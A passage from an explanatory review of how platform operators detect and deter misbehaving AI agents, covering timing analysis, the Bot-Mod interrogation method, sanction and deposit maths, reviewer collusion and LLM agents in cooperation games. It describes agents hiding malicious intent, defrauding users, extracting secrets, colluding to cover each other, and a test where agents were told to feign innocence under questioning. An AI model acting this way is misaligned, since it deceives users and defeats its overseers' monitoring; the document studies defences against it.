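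Better support came from a shutdown of about 44 hours at the start of February 2026, after which every deployer had to reconnect their agent by hand. Irregular posters made up 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This fits the idea that a human was paying close attention to those accounts. But an operator copying the method would have to exclude such an outage from the calculation, because an agent with ten gaps of 4 hours and one of 48 scores more than 1.5 even if it never left its schedule.

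Li also traced six stories that had spread widely, such as agents founding a religion, to the first account that posted about each. None of these accounts had a clearly autonomous rhythm, but two could not be classified. If the other four had been picked at random from the classifiable accounts, there would have been a 29 per cent chance that none had such a rhythm.

Whom the operator should sanction depends on whether a human dictated the agent's posts. If an agent spams on its own schedule, the operator can suspend it until the deployer corrects its instructions. If a human dictated the posts, the operator has to sanction that person, who could otherwise do the same through another agent. Li cites reports that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. The reports also describe a security flaw that let outsiders post as any agent on the site, so banning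 an agent for its posts could have punished a deployer who had done nothing wrong.

Timing alone doesn't show whether an agent is misbehaving. An agent can keep to its schedule and still defraud customers, and many deployers prompt their agents for harmless reasons. A regular rhythm also seems easier to fake than Li suggests. Li argues that keeping it up takes sustained effort, but a person could write posts at any time and have a simple program release them every four hours. People can also use automation to carry out their own plans. Li found that four accounts, probably run by one person, had produced 32.4 per cent of all comments on the site, nearly all in a single day.

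### Questioning a suspect agent

An operator can also ask the agent. That worked with TomWikiAssist, but an agent instructed to conceal its purpose is unlikely to reveal it. Al-Lawati and colleagues designed Bot-Mod for that case. It examines posts that have already passed an ordinary content filter.

1. A language model acting as moderator (Qwen3-8B) reads the post and the name of the community. Bot-Mod takes from it a starting probability for each of five intents: genuine participation, hidden promotion, pushing a political or ideological line, coaxing out secrets or actions, and spam. It then flattens these probabilities, so that the later answers can shift them.
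2. Bot-Mod puts a question to the agent, drawn at random from a bank of twelve. The questions use three techniques from investigative interviewing. Some ask unexpectedly how the agent went about its work, and some request details that the moderator could check, such as the exact links it has shared. Others assert confidently that the agent serves an outside goal and invite it to correct the claim.
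3. Bot-Mod assigns the moderator model each of the five intents in turn, as if it were the agent, and measures how probable the agent's actual answer is under that intent.
4. It raises the probability of intents that explain the answer better than usual and lowers the others.
5. It stops when either the benign intent or the four malicious ones together reach 98 per cent, or after three questions. It flags the agent if the malicious intents hold at least half of the probability.

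The update in the fourth step is a form of Bayes' rule:

*new probability of an intent* ∝ *old probability* × exp(15.4 × (*s* − *m*))

Here *s* is the average log-probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer under that intent, and *m* is the typical value for answers to this kind of question. The researchers fitted the weight of 15.4 on training data. Because there are only five hypotheses, Bot-Mod calculates the probability of each one instead of sampling.

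The method compares how well each possible purpose explains an agent's answer, without judging whether the answer sounds honest. In a simplified case with two intents, suppose the chance of genuine participation, based on the post, is 60 per cent and the chance of promotion is 40 per cent. The agent's answer then scores 0.05 above the typical value under promotion and 0.02 below it under genuine participation. The difference of 0.07, multiplied by 15.4, gives about 1.08, and exp(1.08) is about 2.9. The odds of promotion therefore rise from 0.67 to nearly 2, a probability of about 66 per cent.

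Al-Lawati and colleagues tested Bot-Mod on invented agents. GPT-5 wrote the agents' instructions, based on behaviour seen on Moltbook, and three small language models acted as the agents. The test covered 1,890 posts and comments from the seven communities used in training and 2,196 from six new ones. The table compares Bot-Mod with two simpler methods that use the same moderator model. One classifies the text without asking any questions. The other asks Bot-Mod's questions but has the model read the answers and give a verdict.

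| Method | Malicious caught, familiar communities | Benign flagged, familiar communities | Malicious caught, new communities | Benign flagged, new communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 49.8% | 5.5% | 53.8% | 9.2% |
| Questions, model gives verdict | 63.9% | 14.0% | 69.9% | 15.4% |
| Bot-Mod | 67.2% | 9.1% | 58.3% | 7.0% |

Questioning agents helps identify malicious ones, particularly when they post comments, which are short and reveal little. It is less clear whether Bot-Mod's scoring works better than a plain verdict. In new communities, the verdict method caught more malicious agents than Bot-Mod did, but it also wrongly flagged more than twice as many benign ones. Bot-Mod did worst on agents that tried to coax out secrets such as passwords, and these agents may well be the most harmful kind.

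The researchers also tried to defeat the system by adding one sentence to the malicious agents' instructions, telling them to behave benignly if a moderator questioned them. Bot-Mod then caught slightly more of them (70.6 instead of 67.2 per cent in familiar communities), apparently because a sudden show of innocence does not resemble a genuine participant's answer. The verdict method's rate fell from 63.9 to 52.6 per cent. This was a mild attack, and a deployer who knew how the scoring worked could train an agent to give answers typical of honest participants.

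An operator should also test its own set-up before relying on these error rates. The share of benign agents that Bot-Mod wrongly flagged rose to between 24 and 40 per cent when Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B replaced Qwen3-8B as moderator. Bot-Mod looks for malicious intent, so it does not cover agents that cause harm by accident while following benign instructions.

### How many of the flags are right?

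If few agents defect, most flags can be wrong even when a check has a low false-positive rate. Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 agents, of which 2 per cent defect, and a check detects 90 per cent of defectors but also flags 5 per cent of honest agents. It flags 180 of the 200 defectors and 490 of the 9,800 honest agents, so only about 27 per cent of its flags are right. An operator that banned every flagged agent would remove almost three honest agents for each defector. Wrong flags also weaken deterrence, because agents can be punished even if they behave well.

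In Bot-Mod's test, about 85 per cent of the flags were correct, but more than 43 per cent of the test items came from malicious agents. On a platform where 2 per cent of agents are malicious, the same error rates would mean that only about 13 per cent of flags were correct.

The operator can improve on this by requiring flags from two checks before it acts. If the checks err independently, both flag a given defector with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a given honest agent with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. That leaves about 162 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, so 87 per cent are correct. However, the operator now misses 38 defectors instead of 20.

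| Requirement | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Two flags, independent errors | 162 | 25 | 87% |
| Two flags, half of the wrong ones repeated | 162 | 245 | 40% |

In the last row, the two checks make correlated errors. For example, if one language model misclassifies an honest agent's stilted writing as spam, another model trained on similar text may well do so too. If half of the honest agents that fail the first check also fail the second, 245 wrong flags remain and only 40 per cent of the flags are right. If the second check always gives the same result as the first, the share is 27 per cent, as with one check.

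Bot-Mod treats an agent's answers as independent evidence of the agent's intent, although they come from one conversation and may be correlated. When it reached its 98 per cent confidence threshold, its verdict was right only 93 per cent of the time. Correlated answers would cause this kind of overconfidence, but so could other calibration errors.

Checks are more likely to fail independently if they use different records, such as delivery logs and the text of messages. The operator can test whether two checks do so by running both on agents that it knows to be honest. Among 2,000 such agents, two independent checks that each have a false-positive rate of 5 per cent should flag about five of the same agents. If they flag fifty of the same agents, the second check adds far less evidence than it would if the checks were independent.

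## When does the threat of restriction make cooperation the better choice?

An operator that can identify defectors must also decide how heavily to sanction them. A sanction deters an agent if the agent, or its deployer, expects to lose at least as much from the sanction as it would gain from defecting. The expected loss depends on how often the operator catches defectors, how often it sanctions honest agents by mistake, and how much an agent loses when it is restricted.

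### A single round

In the marketplace's payoff table, an agent that meets a cooperative partner earns 3 units by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Its gain from defecting, *g*, is therefore 2. Suppose the operator catches a defection with probability *p* and then imposes a fine *S*. The expected fine is *pS*, and defecting does not pay if

*pS* ≥ *g*

An operator needs a fine of at least 4 units if it catches half of all defections, and at least 20 if it catches a tenth.

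This rule goes back to the economist Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more utility from it than from spending their time and resources on something else. On this view, offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. If an offence brings an income *Y* and the punishment costs the offender *f*, the expected utility is

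*p* × U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × U(*Y*)

where U is the utility of a given income. For a risk-neutral offender, who values a gamble at its average payoff, this comes to *Y* − *pf*. The offence does not pay if *pf* is at least as large as the amount by which *Y* exceeds the honest alternative.

In Becker's formula, offenders keep *Y* even if they are convicted. In *ECO/CPO-DAG*, a proposal for penalising false records in supply chains, Cochinescu (2026) calculates that if detection also reverses the gain, the penalty has to exceed *g*(1 − *p*)/*p* instead of *g*/*p*, where *g* is the gain and *p* is the probability of detection. With *g* = 2 and *p* = 0.5, that halves the threshold from 4 units to 2. A marketplace that holds payments in escrow could reverse the gain and so keep its fines low. But with *p* = 0.1 the threshold falls only from 20 to 18, because most cheats go undetected and keep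 their gain.

Some defections keep benefiting the defector long after the act. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies committees whose members jointly hold a key to encrypted blockchain transactions. Members who sell the key to a trader can profit in every later round in which it still works, so the penalty must cover the profit from all those rounds to deter a sale. If the key never expires, each round is worth *v*, and a payment in the next round is worth only a fraction *δ* of one now, that total is *v*/(1 − *δ*), compared with *v* for a single round.

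Suppose an agent sells a customer's password that is worth 2 units a round, and *δ* is 0.9. The agent gains 20 units if the password keeps working, but only 2 if it changes every round. An operator can therefore strengthen deterrence by limiting how long stolen access works, without catching more offenders or raising fines.

The single-round rule doesn't account for honest agents that the operator sanctions by mistake. It also treats the penalty as a fixed sum, but an agent that is suspended or banned loses whatever it would have earned by staying on the platform.

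### Many rounds

Suppose the operator decides after each round which agents to restrict. Four quantities now matter besides the gain *g*:

- *p* is the probability that an agent is restricted after a round in which it defected.
- *q* is the probability that an agent is restricted after a round in which it cooperated.
- *d* is the discount factor, the present value of one unit earned in the next round. A *d* of 0.9 can mean that the deployer prefers early income, or that the agent's work has a 10 per cent chance of ending each round for unrelated reasons.
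- *L* is the value the agent loses through the restriction, measured from the round in which it begins.

Defecting adds *g* to the agent's income now. It also raises the probability of losing *L* in the next round from *q* to *p*. Cooperation is therefore at least as good as defection if

*g* ≤ *d*(*p* − *q*)*L*

This condition compares steady cooperation with defecting once and then returning to cooperation. Checking single defections is enough because if none of them benefits the agent, a longer series of defections won't either. Game theorists call this the one-shot deviation principle.

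To find *L* for a permanent ban, let *V* be the value of an honest agent's place on the platform. If all other agents cooperate, the agent earns 3 units now and keeps its place for the next round with probability 1 − *q*:

*V* = 3 + *d*(1 − *q*)*V*, so *V* = 3 / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*))

A banned agent earns nothing, so it loses all of *V*. With *d* = 0.9 and no false positives, *V* is 30 units. The condition becomes 2 ≤ 27*p*, so *p* must be at least about 0.074. The operator has to catch only about one defection in thirteen, because an agent that is caught loses all its future income.

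If the operator also bans 5 per cent of honest agents each round, *p* must be at least about 0.157. Part of this increase offsets the 5 per cent risk of a ban that an agent faces even when it behaves well. The rest is needed because an honest agent now expects to lose its place eventually, which reduces *V* to 20.7 units and gives the agent less reason to protect its place.

| False-positive rate per round (*q*) | Value of an honest agent's place (*V*) | Lowest detection rate that deters (*p*) |
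|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 0.074 |
| 0.01 | 27.5 | 0.091 |
| 0.05 | 20.7 | 0.157 |
| 0.10 | 15.8 | 0.241 |
| 0.20 | 10.7 | 0.407 |

### Selective and blanket restriction

The difference *p* − *q* measures how much an agent's own conduct changes its risk of restriction. Under a blanket restriction, honest and dishonest agents run the same risk, so *p* = *q* and the right-hand side of the condition is zero, however severe the restriction is. For example, eBay's rule against agents that place orders without human review may discourage deployers from sending such agents, but it gives them no reason to make the agents they do send behave honestly.

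An operator can sometimes deter defection better by catching fewer defectors. The check in the earlier example has *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.05. If the operator runs it every round and bans every agent it flags, a defector's expected loss, *d*(*p* − *q*)*L*, is 15.8 units. If the operator bans only agents flagged by two independent checks (*p* = 0.81, *q* = 0.0025), the expected loss rises to 21.3 units because an honest agent's place is worth much more.

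Cochinescu's protocol goes further, automatically taking a party's deposit only if that party's own signed records prove the violation, as when one company reports the same goods in two places at once. If two companies contradict each other, the protocol records the conflict but penalises neither, since either might be telling the truth. This keeps *q* close to zero, but *p* is also zero for a company that lies consistently, because its records never contradict each other.

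Under collective punishment, one persistent defector can remove the deterrent for everyone else. Suppose the operator catches each defection with probability 0.5 and closes the marketplace permanently as soon as it catches one. If everyone else is honest, an agent that defects raises the risk of closure from 0 to 0.5, which is enough to deter it. But if one other agent defects every round, the risk is already 0.5, and a second defector raises it only to 0.75. A place in this marketplace is worth just 5.5 units, so the second defector's expected loss is about 1.2 units, less than the 2 units it gains by defecting.

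### Severity and certainty

A suspension of *T* rounds costs an agent its income during those rounds. With no false positives, that loss is

*L* = 30 × (1 − 0.9<sup>*T*</sup>)

The table shows the shortest suspension that makes defection unprofitable.

| Detection rate (*p*) | Shortest suspension that deters |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1 round |
| 0.5 | 2 rounds |
| 0.2 | 5 rounds |
| 0.1 | 13 rounds |
| 0.08 | 25 rounds |
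| 0.07 | None; even a permanent ban is too weak |

Each extra round of suspension adds less to the expected loss from a defection, because distant income counts for little today. With *p* = 0.1 and a suspension of 13 rounds, the expected loss is 2.0 units. Doubling the detection rate raises it to 4.0, while doubling the suspension to 26 rounds raises it only to 2.5.

Becker discussed a different reason for preferring certainty, based on offenders' attitudes to risk. Judges commonly believed that the probability of conviction affected crime more than the severity of punishment. In Becker's model, this is true only if offenders like risk. If they are risk-neutral, doubling the probability has the same effect as doubling the punishment, and if they dislike risk, severity has more effect. He cited estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability usually mattered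 more. Language-model agents may have different attitudes to risk, but the effect of discounting in the suspension example applies even to a risk-neutral agent.

Making penalties harsher is cheaper than catching more offenders, because a harsher penalty can be written into the rules at little cost, while catching more offenders requires staff and equipment. Becker showed that if offenders are risk-neutral, and judges convict as readily when penalties are harsh, the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and punish them extremely severely. He suggested that this saving helps explain why governments have combined harsh sentences with few convictions. He also noted that judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very harsh, which makes each conviction more expensive.

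A platform has two further reasons not to copy this policy. It can take away only what the agent has at stake there, which limits how severe a penalty can be. Harsh penalties also fall on innocent agents. With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.05, a two-round suspension is enough to deter defection, and it lowers the value of an honest agent's place from 30 to 27.6 units. A permanent ban would lower it to 20.7, even though the suspension already deters defection.

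The type of penalty also affects other participants. Becker pointed out that a fine mostly transfers money from the offender to someone else, whereas imprisonment also hurts the rest of society. Suspending a seller is more like imprisonment, because its customers lose a service they may have wanted.

### Agents that do not look ahead

The condition assumes that someone weighs future losses against present gains. With a permanent ban and no false positives, the lowest detection rate that deters defection is 2(1 − *d*)/(3*d*), where *d* is the value the agent places on the next round relative to the present one. If the agent values the next round half as much as the present one, this rate is 0.67. Below *d* = 0.4, no ban deters the agent, even if the operator catches every defection.

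It is unclear what discount factor, if any, describes a language-model agent. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, some models cooperated when they met the same partner repeatedly. These models may have been looking ahead or repeating a familiar pattern of returning favours.

The deployer may weigh the risk of restriction even if the agent never does. Becker did not require offenders to have perfect knowledge or calculate quickly, but the agent or deployer must know that the penalty exists. If the operator announces a ban only after the misbehavior, it cannot have deterred the agent.

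Restriction can also reduce defection without deterring anyone. As Becker observed, people in prison cannot commit the same offences outside it. An agent that defects every round and ignores threats will defect 1/*p* times on average before the operator permanently bans it, where *p* is the chance of catching each defection. That is two defections if the operator catches half of them and ten if it catches a tenth. The operator can lower this number only by catching a larger share of defections, which brings the ban sooner.

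### Deployers with little to lose

Becker measured the cost of a prison sentence partly by the prisoner's discounted lost earnings, so the same sentence costs a high earner more. A ban likewise takes more from an agent that earns more. An established agent earning 3 units a round loses 30 through a ban, while a newcomer earning half a unit a round loses only 5. If each could gain 2 units by cheating, the operator would have to catch 44 per cent of the newcomer's defections to deter it, compared with 7.4 per cent of the established agent's.

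A deposit can make up the difference. If the newcomer also forfeits a deposit of 15 units when the operator bans it, its total loss is 20 units, and a detection rate of 11 per cent is enough. This assumes that the operator never bans honest newcomers by mistake. If it sometimes does, they risk their deposits as well and may decide not to join.

Deployers can have little to lose for other reasons. If one deployer runs ten similar agents and the operator bans one, the other nine may take over its jobs. If a banned deployer can open a new account, *L* is no larger than the cost of doing so. If a deployer plans to withdraw an agent after the current round, it loses nothing when the agent is banned, however much the agent earned before.

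*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes an economy of agents on a blockchain that links every agent to a human owner. If an agent misbehaves, its owner loses part of a deposit, so the loss falls on someone who can correct the agent. But Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that an owner who is willing to accept the loss can keep a malicious agent running until someone detects it. For example, a company that wants to sabotage a competitor's marketplace may regard the loss as a reasonable expense.

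### When other agents defect too

The value of 30 units for a place on the platform assumes that all other agents cooperate. If many defect, a place is worth less, and so is the threat of losing it. Suppose a constant share *x* of the agents cooperates and there are no false positives. An honest agent then earns 3*x* units a round on average, and its gain from defecting is 1 + *x*. A permanent ban deters it only if

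*x* ≥ 1 / (27*p* − 1)

With *p* = 0.5, cooperation is the better choice only if at least 8 per cent of the agents already cooperate, and with *p* = 0.1 the threshold rises to 59 per cent. The same rule and detection rate can therefore support cooperation on one platform and fail on another, depending on how many agents there already cooperate.

If everyone defects, the threat of a ban can't restore cooperation by itself. An agent that switches to cooperation earns 0 instead of 1, and the place on the platform that it protects is worth little. Even if the operator catches every defection, a defector earns 1 unit now and expects to lose only 0.9 through the ban. The platform has two equilibria, universal cooperation and universal defection, because no agent gains by changing its behaviour alone in either case.

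The size of a fine, unlike the loss from a ban, doesn't depend on what other agents do. Defection gains an agent 2 units against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. If the expected fine is greater than 2 units, cooperation is the better choice in both cases, and universal defection is no longer stable. An operator that takes over a platform full of cheats may therefore need to start with fines or forfeited deposits. Bans can still help if they remove defectors and the replacements are more honest, until there are enough cooperators for the threat of a ban to make cooperation the better choice.

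### When partners change

Without an operator, a cheated agent can refuse to deal with the cheat again, but this threat is weak if there are many other partners. With 20 equally likely partners, losing one reduces an agent's payoff by an average of 0.15 units in each later round, or 1.35 units in present value, which is less than the 2 units it gains by cheating. Under these payoffs, personal refusal alone deters cheating only if there are 13 or fewer partners.

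*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows how self-interested players can sustain cooperation even though their partners change, because an agent that cheats one partner risks sanctions from others. It describes two ways to achieve this, which require very different amounts of information.

In one version, players know only what has happened to them. A player who has been cheated starts cheating later partners, who then do the same, until defection has spread through the whole community. Nobody wants to set off this collapse, so everyone cooperates. This is collective punishment, because most of the players who suffer did nothing wrong. A late delivery that looks like cheating could also set off the collapse.

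*Noise Tolerant Community Enforcement* analyses a milder version in which a failed exchange triggers punishment only with some probability. This makes participants less vulnerable to accidental failures, but they still do worse as those failures become more frequent and as agents can gain more by defecting.

In Kandori's other version, each player carries a label that summarises its standing and changes with its conduct according to fixed rules. Partners can then treat a known cheat differently from an honest player, even if they have never met either before. These labels let the community sustain any outcome that benefits all its members, provided that they value the future enough. A suspension notice on a platform similarly lets every partner act on what the operator knows, so an agent caught defecting loses all its partners instead of just one.

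Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, describe the threat of exclusion as powerful in small groups whose members can observe each other accurately. A platform operator can extend that threat to a large marketplace only if it also keeps accurate records of agents' behavior. If the operator wrongly labels an honest agent as misbehaving, the agent loses every partner at once, whereas it would lose only one if a single partner misjudged it.

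### Agents that cover for each other

So far, each agent has decided alone whether to defect. Agents that act together can change both the gain and the detection rate, *p*. Cochinescu points out that if several parties share the gain from one false record, each receives less and is easier to deter. But if they hide each other's misconduct, *p* falls. Suppose two sellers each gain 2 units and vouch for each other's deliveries, which reduces *p* from 10 to 5 per cent. That is below the 7.4 per cent needed for a permanent ban to deter them.

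A larger group can be easier to catch. *TEE-BFT* (2025), which models collusion among data centre providers, assumes that each member might independently expose the plan. If each has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of discovery is 27 per cent for a group of three and 41 per cent for a group of five. This helps the operator as long as the colluding agents don't control the process meant to catch them.

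Ruan and Zhang calculate how collusion weakens a check in which three agents review the same piece of work and the platform accepts it if two approve. The difficult case is work that is correctly formatted but subtly wrong. Ruan and Zhang assume that each honest reviewer has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the error. If all three are honest, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent. With one colluding reviewer, it is 75 per cent. Ruan and Zhang put it at zero with two colluding reviewers, because those two can approve the work whatever the third finds.

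| Colluding reviewers | Assumed probability | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1% | 87.5% |
| 1 | 27.9% | 75% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 0% |

Weighted by these probabilities, the average detection rate is 80.5 per cent. The platform confiscates a third of an offender's deposit, so defection does not pay on average if

deposit × 0.805 × 0.33 ≥ profit from defection

The deposit has to be about 3.76 times the possible profit, so an agent that could steal $100,000 on a task would have to deposit $376,259. The multiple is this high mainly because the platform takes only a third of the deposit. If it took all of it, about $124,000 would be enough.

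These figures are based on assumptions, not observed behaviour. Ruan and Zhang assume that each reviewer has a 12 per cent chance of being willing to collude, independently of the others. If they assume that a registration deposit deters malicious agents less strongly, the average detection rate falls from 80.5 to 59.5 per cent and the necessary deposit rises to about $509,000. If the honest reviewers all make the same mistakes, as copies of one model might, the necessary deposit rises to about $631,000.

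The average detection rate applies to a cheat that doesn't know who will review its work. The most important case is a cheat that already has two of the three reviewers on its side. It knows it won't be detected, so no deposit deters it. The assumption that reviewers act independently is least plausible in this case, since agents collude by coordinating and one deployer could control several reviewers. With five reviewers, a cheat needs three of them on its side and the average detection rate rises to 93.4 per cent, but the work costs two thirds more.

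Large deposits also burden honest agents. At 10 per cent annual interest, locking up $376,259 for one day costs about $103, while running the language model for a task typically costs a dollar or less. Ruan and Zhang warn that such costs could leave the work to a few wealthy deployers. Their condition also has no term for false positives. If the platform wrongly penalised 5 per cent of honest agents, an honest agent would lose about $6,200 per task on average, far more than the cost of locking up the deposit.

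Ruan and Zhang conclude that no finite deposit is large enough to deter misconduct that no check can detect, such as using slightly more computing power than a task needs. They recommend rate limits and monitoring of unusual payments instead.

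## Does punishment or exclusion by other agents sustain cooperation?

An operator can't watch every exchange, and open infrastructure may have no operator. The agents could police each other by paying to reduce a defector's earnings, voting it out or refusing to cooperate with it. All three methods have worked well in experiments with people. Language-model agents sometimes cooperate as much as people do, but there is little sign that punishment is the reason.

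### Experiments with people

Most of these experiments use a public goods game. In a common version, four people each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each member, including those who contributed nothing. A member who contributes *c* tokens earns

20 − *c* + 0.4 × (total in the pot)

A member loses 0.6 tokens on balance for each token they contribute, but the group gains 0.6. If everyone contributes all their tokens, each member earns 32 instead of 20. A free-rider among three full contributors earns 44, while the others earn 24.

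Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, let members of a public goods game pay to reduce each other's income in an added stage. People punish even though a purely selfish member would leave it to the others, since everyone benefits if a free-rider reforms but only the punisher pays. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, reports that in the final round of later experiments of this kind, people contributed about 3.0 tokens without punishment and 15.2 with it.

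Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) found that in some societies, participants punished those who contributed the most as well as those who contributed little. This antisocial punishment weakens the incentive to contribute.

Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let participants choose each round between a group with sanctions and one without. Many avoided the sanctioning group at first, but by the end 92.9 per cent had chosen it. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let participants vote members out of the group, and contributions rose close to the maximum.

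### Choosing a group that can punish

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, adapted the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues for language models. Seven agents played 15 rounds, each of which had three steps:

1. Each agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't.
2. Each agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute to its group's pot. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6, and the group's members shared it equally.
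3. Members of the sanctioning group saw each other's contributions and could spend up to 20 further tokens on sanctions. A token spent on a reward gave another member 1 token, and a token spent on punishment took 3 away.

A small amount of punishment could deter free-riding in this game. If all seven agents were in the sanctioning group, an agent that contributed nothing instead of 20 tokens would gain about 15.4 tokens, but it would lose 18 if each of the other six spent one token punishing it.

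The table shows what the agents did. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count an agent as a free-rider in any round where it contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Mean contribution | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward | Free-riding | Payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 92.9% at the end | 1.66 | Near 0 at the end | Not given |
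| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% | 43.5 |
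| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% | 39.8 |

Llama contributed about as much as people did but almost never punished. Every model used rewards more than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. GPT-4o chose the sanctioning group in nearly every round and punished almost nobody.

The payoffs show how much damage the punishments did. Rewards cancel out across the group, because one agent gains exactly what another spends. A punishment destroys 4 tokens, 1 from the punisher and 3 from the target. The average payoff per round is therefore

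40 + 0.6 × (average contribution) − 4 × (punishments per agent)

With o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, contributions alone would have produced about 47.5 tokens per agent. The agents earned 37.0 per agent, so punishment must have destroyed more than 10 tokens per agent each round. Each agent would have ended up with more, 40 tokens, if nobody had contributed or punished.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less than conventional ones. They used GPT-4o to classify the reasons agents gave for their choices. Agents in groups where cooperation grew were 63.4 percentage points more likely to argue for cooperation than agents in groups where it collapsed. Agents in the collapsing groups more often cited the game's equilibrium, in which nobody contributes, or said they wanted to benefit from others'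 contributions. One o1-mini agent explained that contributing nothing was best in a group that couldn't punish it. The model chose the group without punishment in 72 per cent of cases, so its free-riding is better evidence of how agents avoid sanctions than of how they respond to them.

The evidence that reasoning reduces contributions is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Contributions by o3-mini rose with its reasoning setting, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, although the highest setting had only one run. The o1-preview result also comes from a single run, because of the model's cost. The conventional and reasoning models also differ in many ways besides reasoning.

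It is also unclear whether the sanctions caused any of the cooperation. Agents could choose the sanctioning group in every run, so there is no comparison with runs that lacked one. The o3-mini agents at the medium setting always chose it but contributed only 11 tokens, while GPT-4o-mini chose it much less often and contributed nearly 15. Llama may have contributed simply because it tends to do so in this kind of game. When the researchers varied the payoffs and the wording for Llama and o1-mini, Llama mostly kept cooperating and o1-mini mostly kept defecting.

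### Adding punishment to a fixed group

Teo's experiment does have a comparison without punishment. It uses the four-player game described above, over 10 rounds, with six sizes of Qwen 2.5. In the punishment version, each agent saw the contributions and could then assign up to 10 points to every other member. Each point took 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, who did not learn who had assigned it.

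The table gives average contributions in the final round. Model sizes are in billions of parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training.

| Players | Change with punishment | With punishment | Without punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about +12 | 15.2 | 3.0 |
| 32B | −0.51 | 7.50 | 8.01 |
| 14B | −2.18 | 10.29 | 12.47 |
| 7B | −1.97 | 13.59 | 15.56 |
| 3B | −2.32 | 9.12 | 11.45 |
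| 1.5B | −2.20 | 10.79 | 12.99 |
| 0.5B | −0.25 | 9.53 | 9.78 |

Part of the contrast comes from how contributions change without punishment. People's contributions fall by about 0.9 tokens a round, so punishment can prevent a decline, whereas the models' contributions stayed flat or rose slightly. The models still ended well below 20 tokens, so punishment had plenty of room to raise their contributions.

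The agents often punished cooperators. In the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models, members who contributed more also received more punishment. People who punish cooperators are sometimes retaliating against those who punished them, so Teo looked for signs of revenge, but found almost no relationship between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

Teo suggests instead that these models reflexively punish the most conspicuous contributor, starting in the first round. That fits the 1.5B and 14B models but not the 7B model, which punished low contributors more in the first round and only later reversed this pattern.

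The largest model mostly punished low contributors. Members received about 0.25 more punishment for each token they withheld. If this figure counts punishment points, a member gained 0.6 tokens by withholding one but lost 0.75 to punishment, so free-riding lost tokens on average. Yet contributions did not rise. The agents may not have recognised the pattern, or they may not have adjusted to it. Teo's other tests suggest that they did not adjust, because these models also kept contributing their usual amount in a round they were told was the last, when a selfish player would stop contributing.

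The small negative effects in the table come from a version that called the sanction a "deduction". When Teo called it a "fee" instead, the 7B model contributed 16.03 tokens, slightly more than without punishment. The 14B model's contributions ranged from 5.92 to 10.70 tokens depending on the label. These differences are larger than the apparent effect of punishment and follow no consistent pattern, so it is safer to conclude that punishment brought no clear benefit than that it reduced cooperation.

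Teo cautions that the relationship between contributing and being punished needs replication, because it changes direction with model size and shifts substantially with the wording. Teo also notes that the software that read the agents' answers recorded a zero whenever it could not find a number, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded. The study is a working draft by a single author, and results from these small models may not carry over to larger ones.

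### Voting members out

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) studied exclusion among five agents that share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. Each agent needs 7 fish a round to survive. The fish left in the lake double after each round, up to the lake's capacity. After fishing, the agents hold a discussion and can propose laws written as short programs. Software tests each proposal and shows the voters a summary of it and its immediate effects. A law that wins a majority runs automatically every round.

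Such laws can cap catches, take back fish caught above the cap, redistribute savings or remove a member for good. Rehm compared three fisheries:

- In the abundant one, the lake can yield 50 fish a round, and the agents need 35.
- In the strained one, the yield falls to 32.5, so the agents have to save early surpluses to survive.
- In the fatal one, the yield falls to 28, which is enough for only four agents.

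The agents often proposed removing members. In the standard version of the experiment, 464 of 2,171 proposals (about 21 per cent) could remove members, but only 13 of these passed. The pass rate was 1.6 per cent when voters saw the name of someone who would be removed at once, and 7.1 per cent when removal depended on a future condition.

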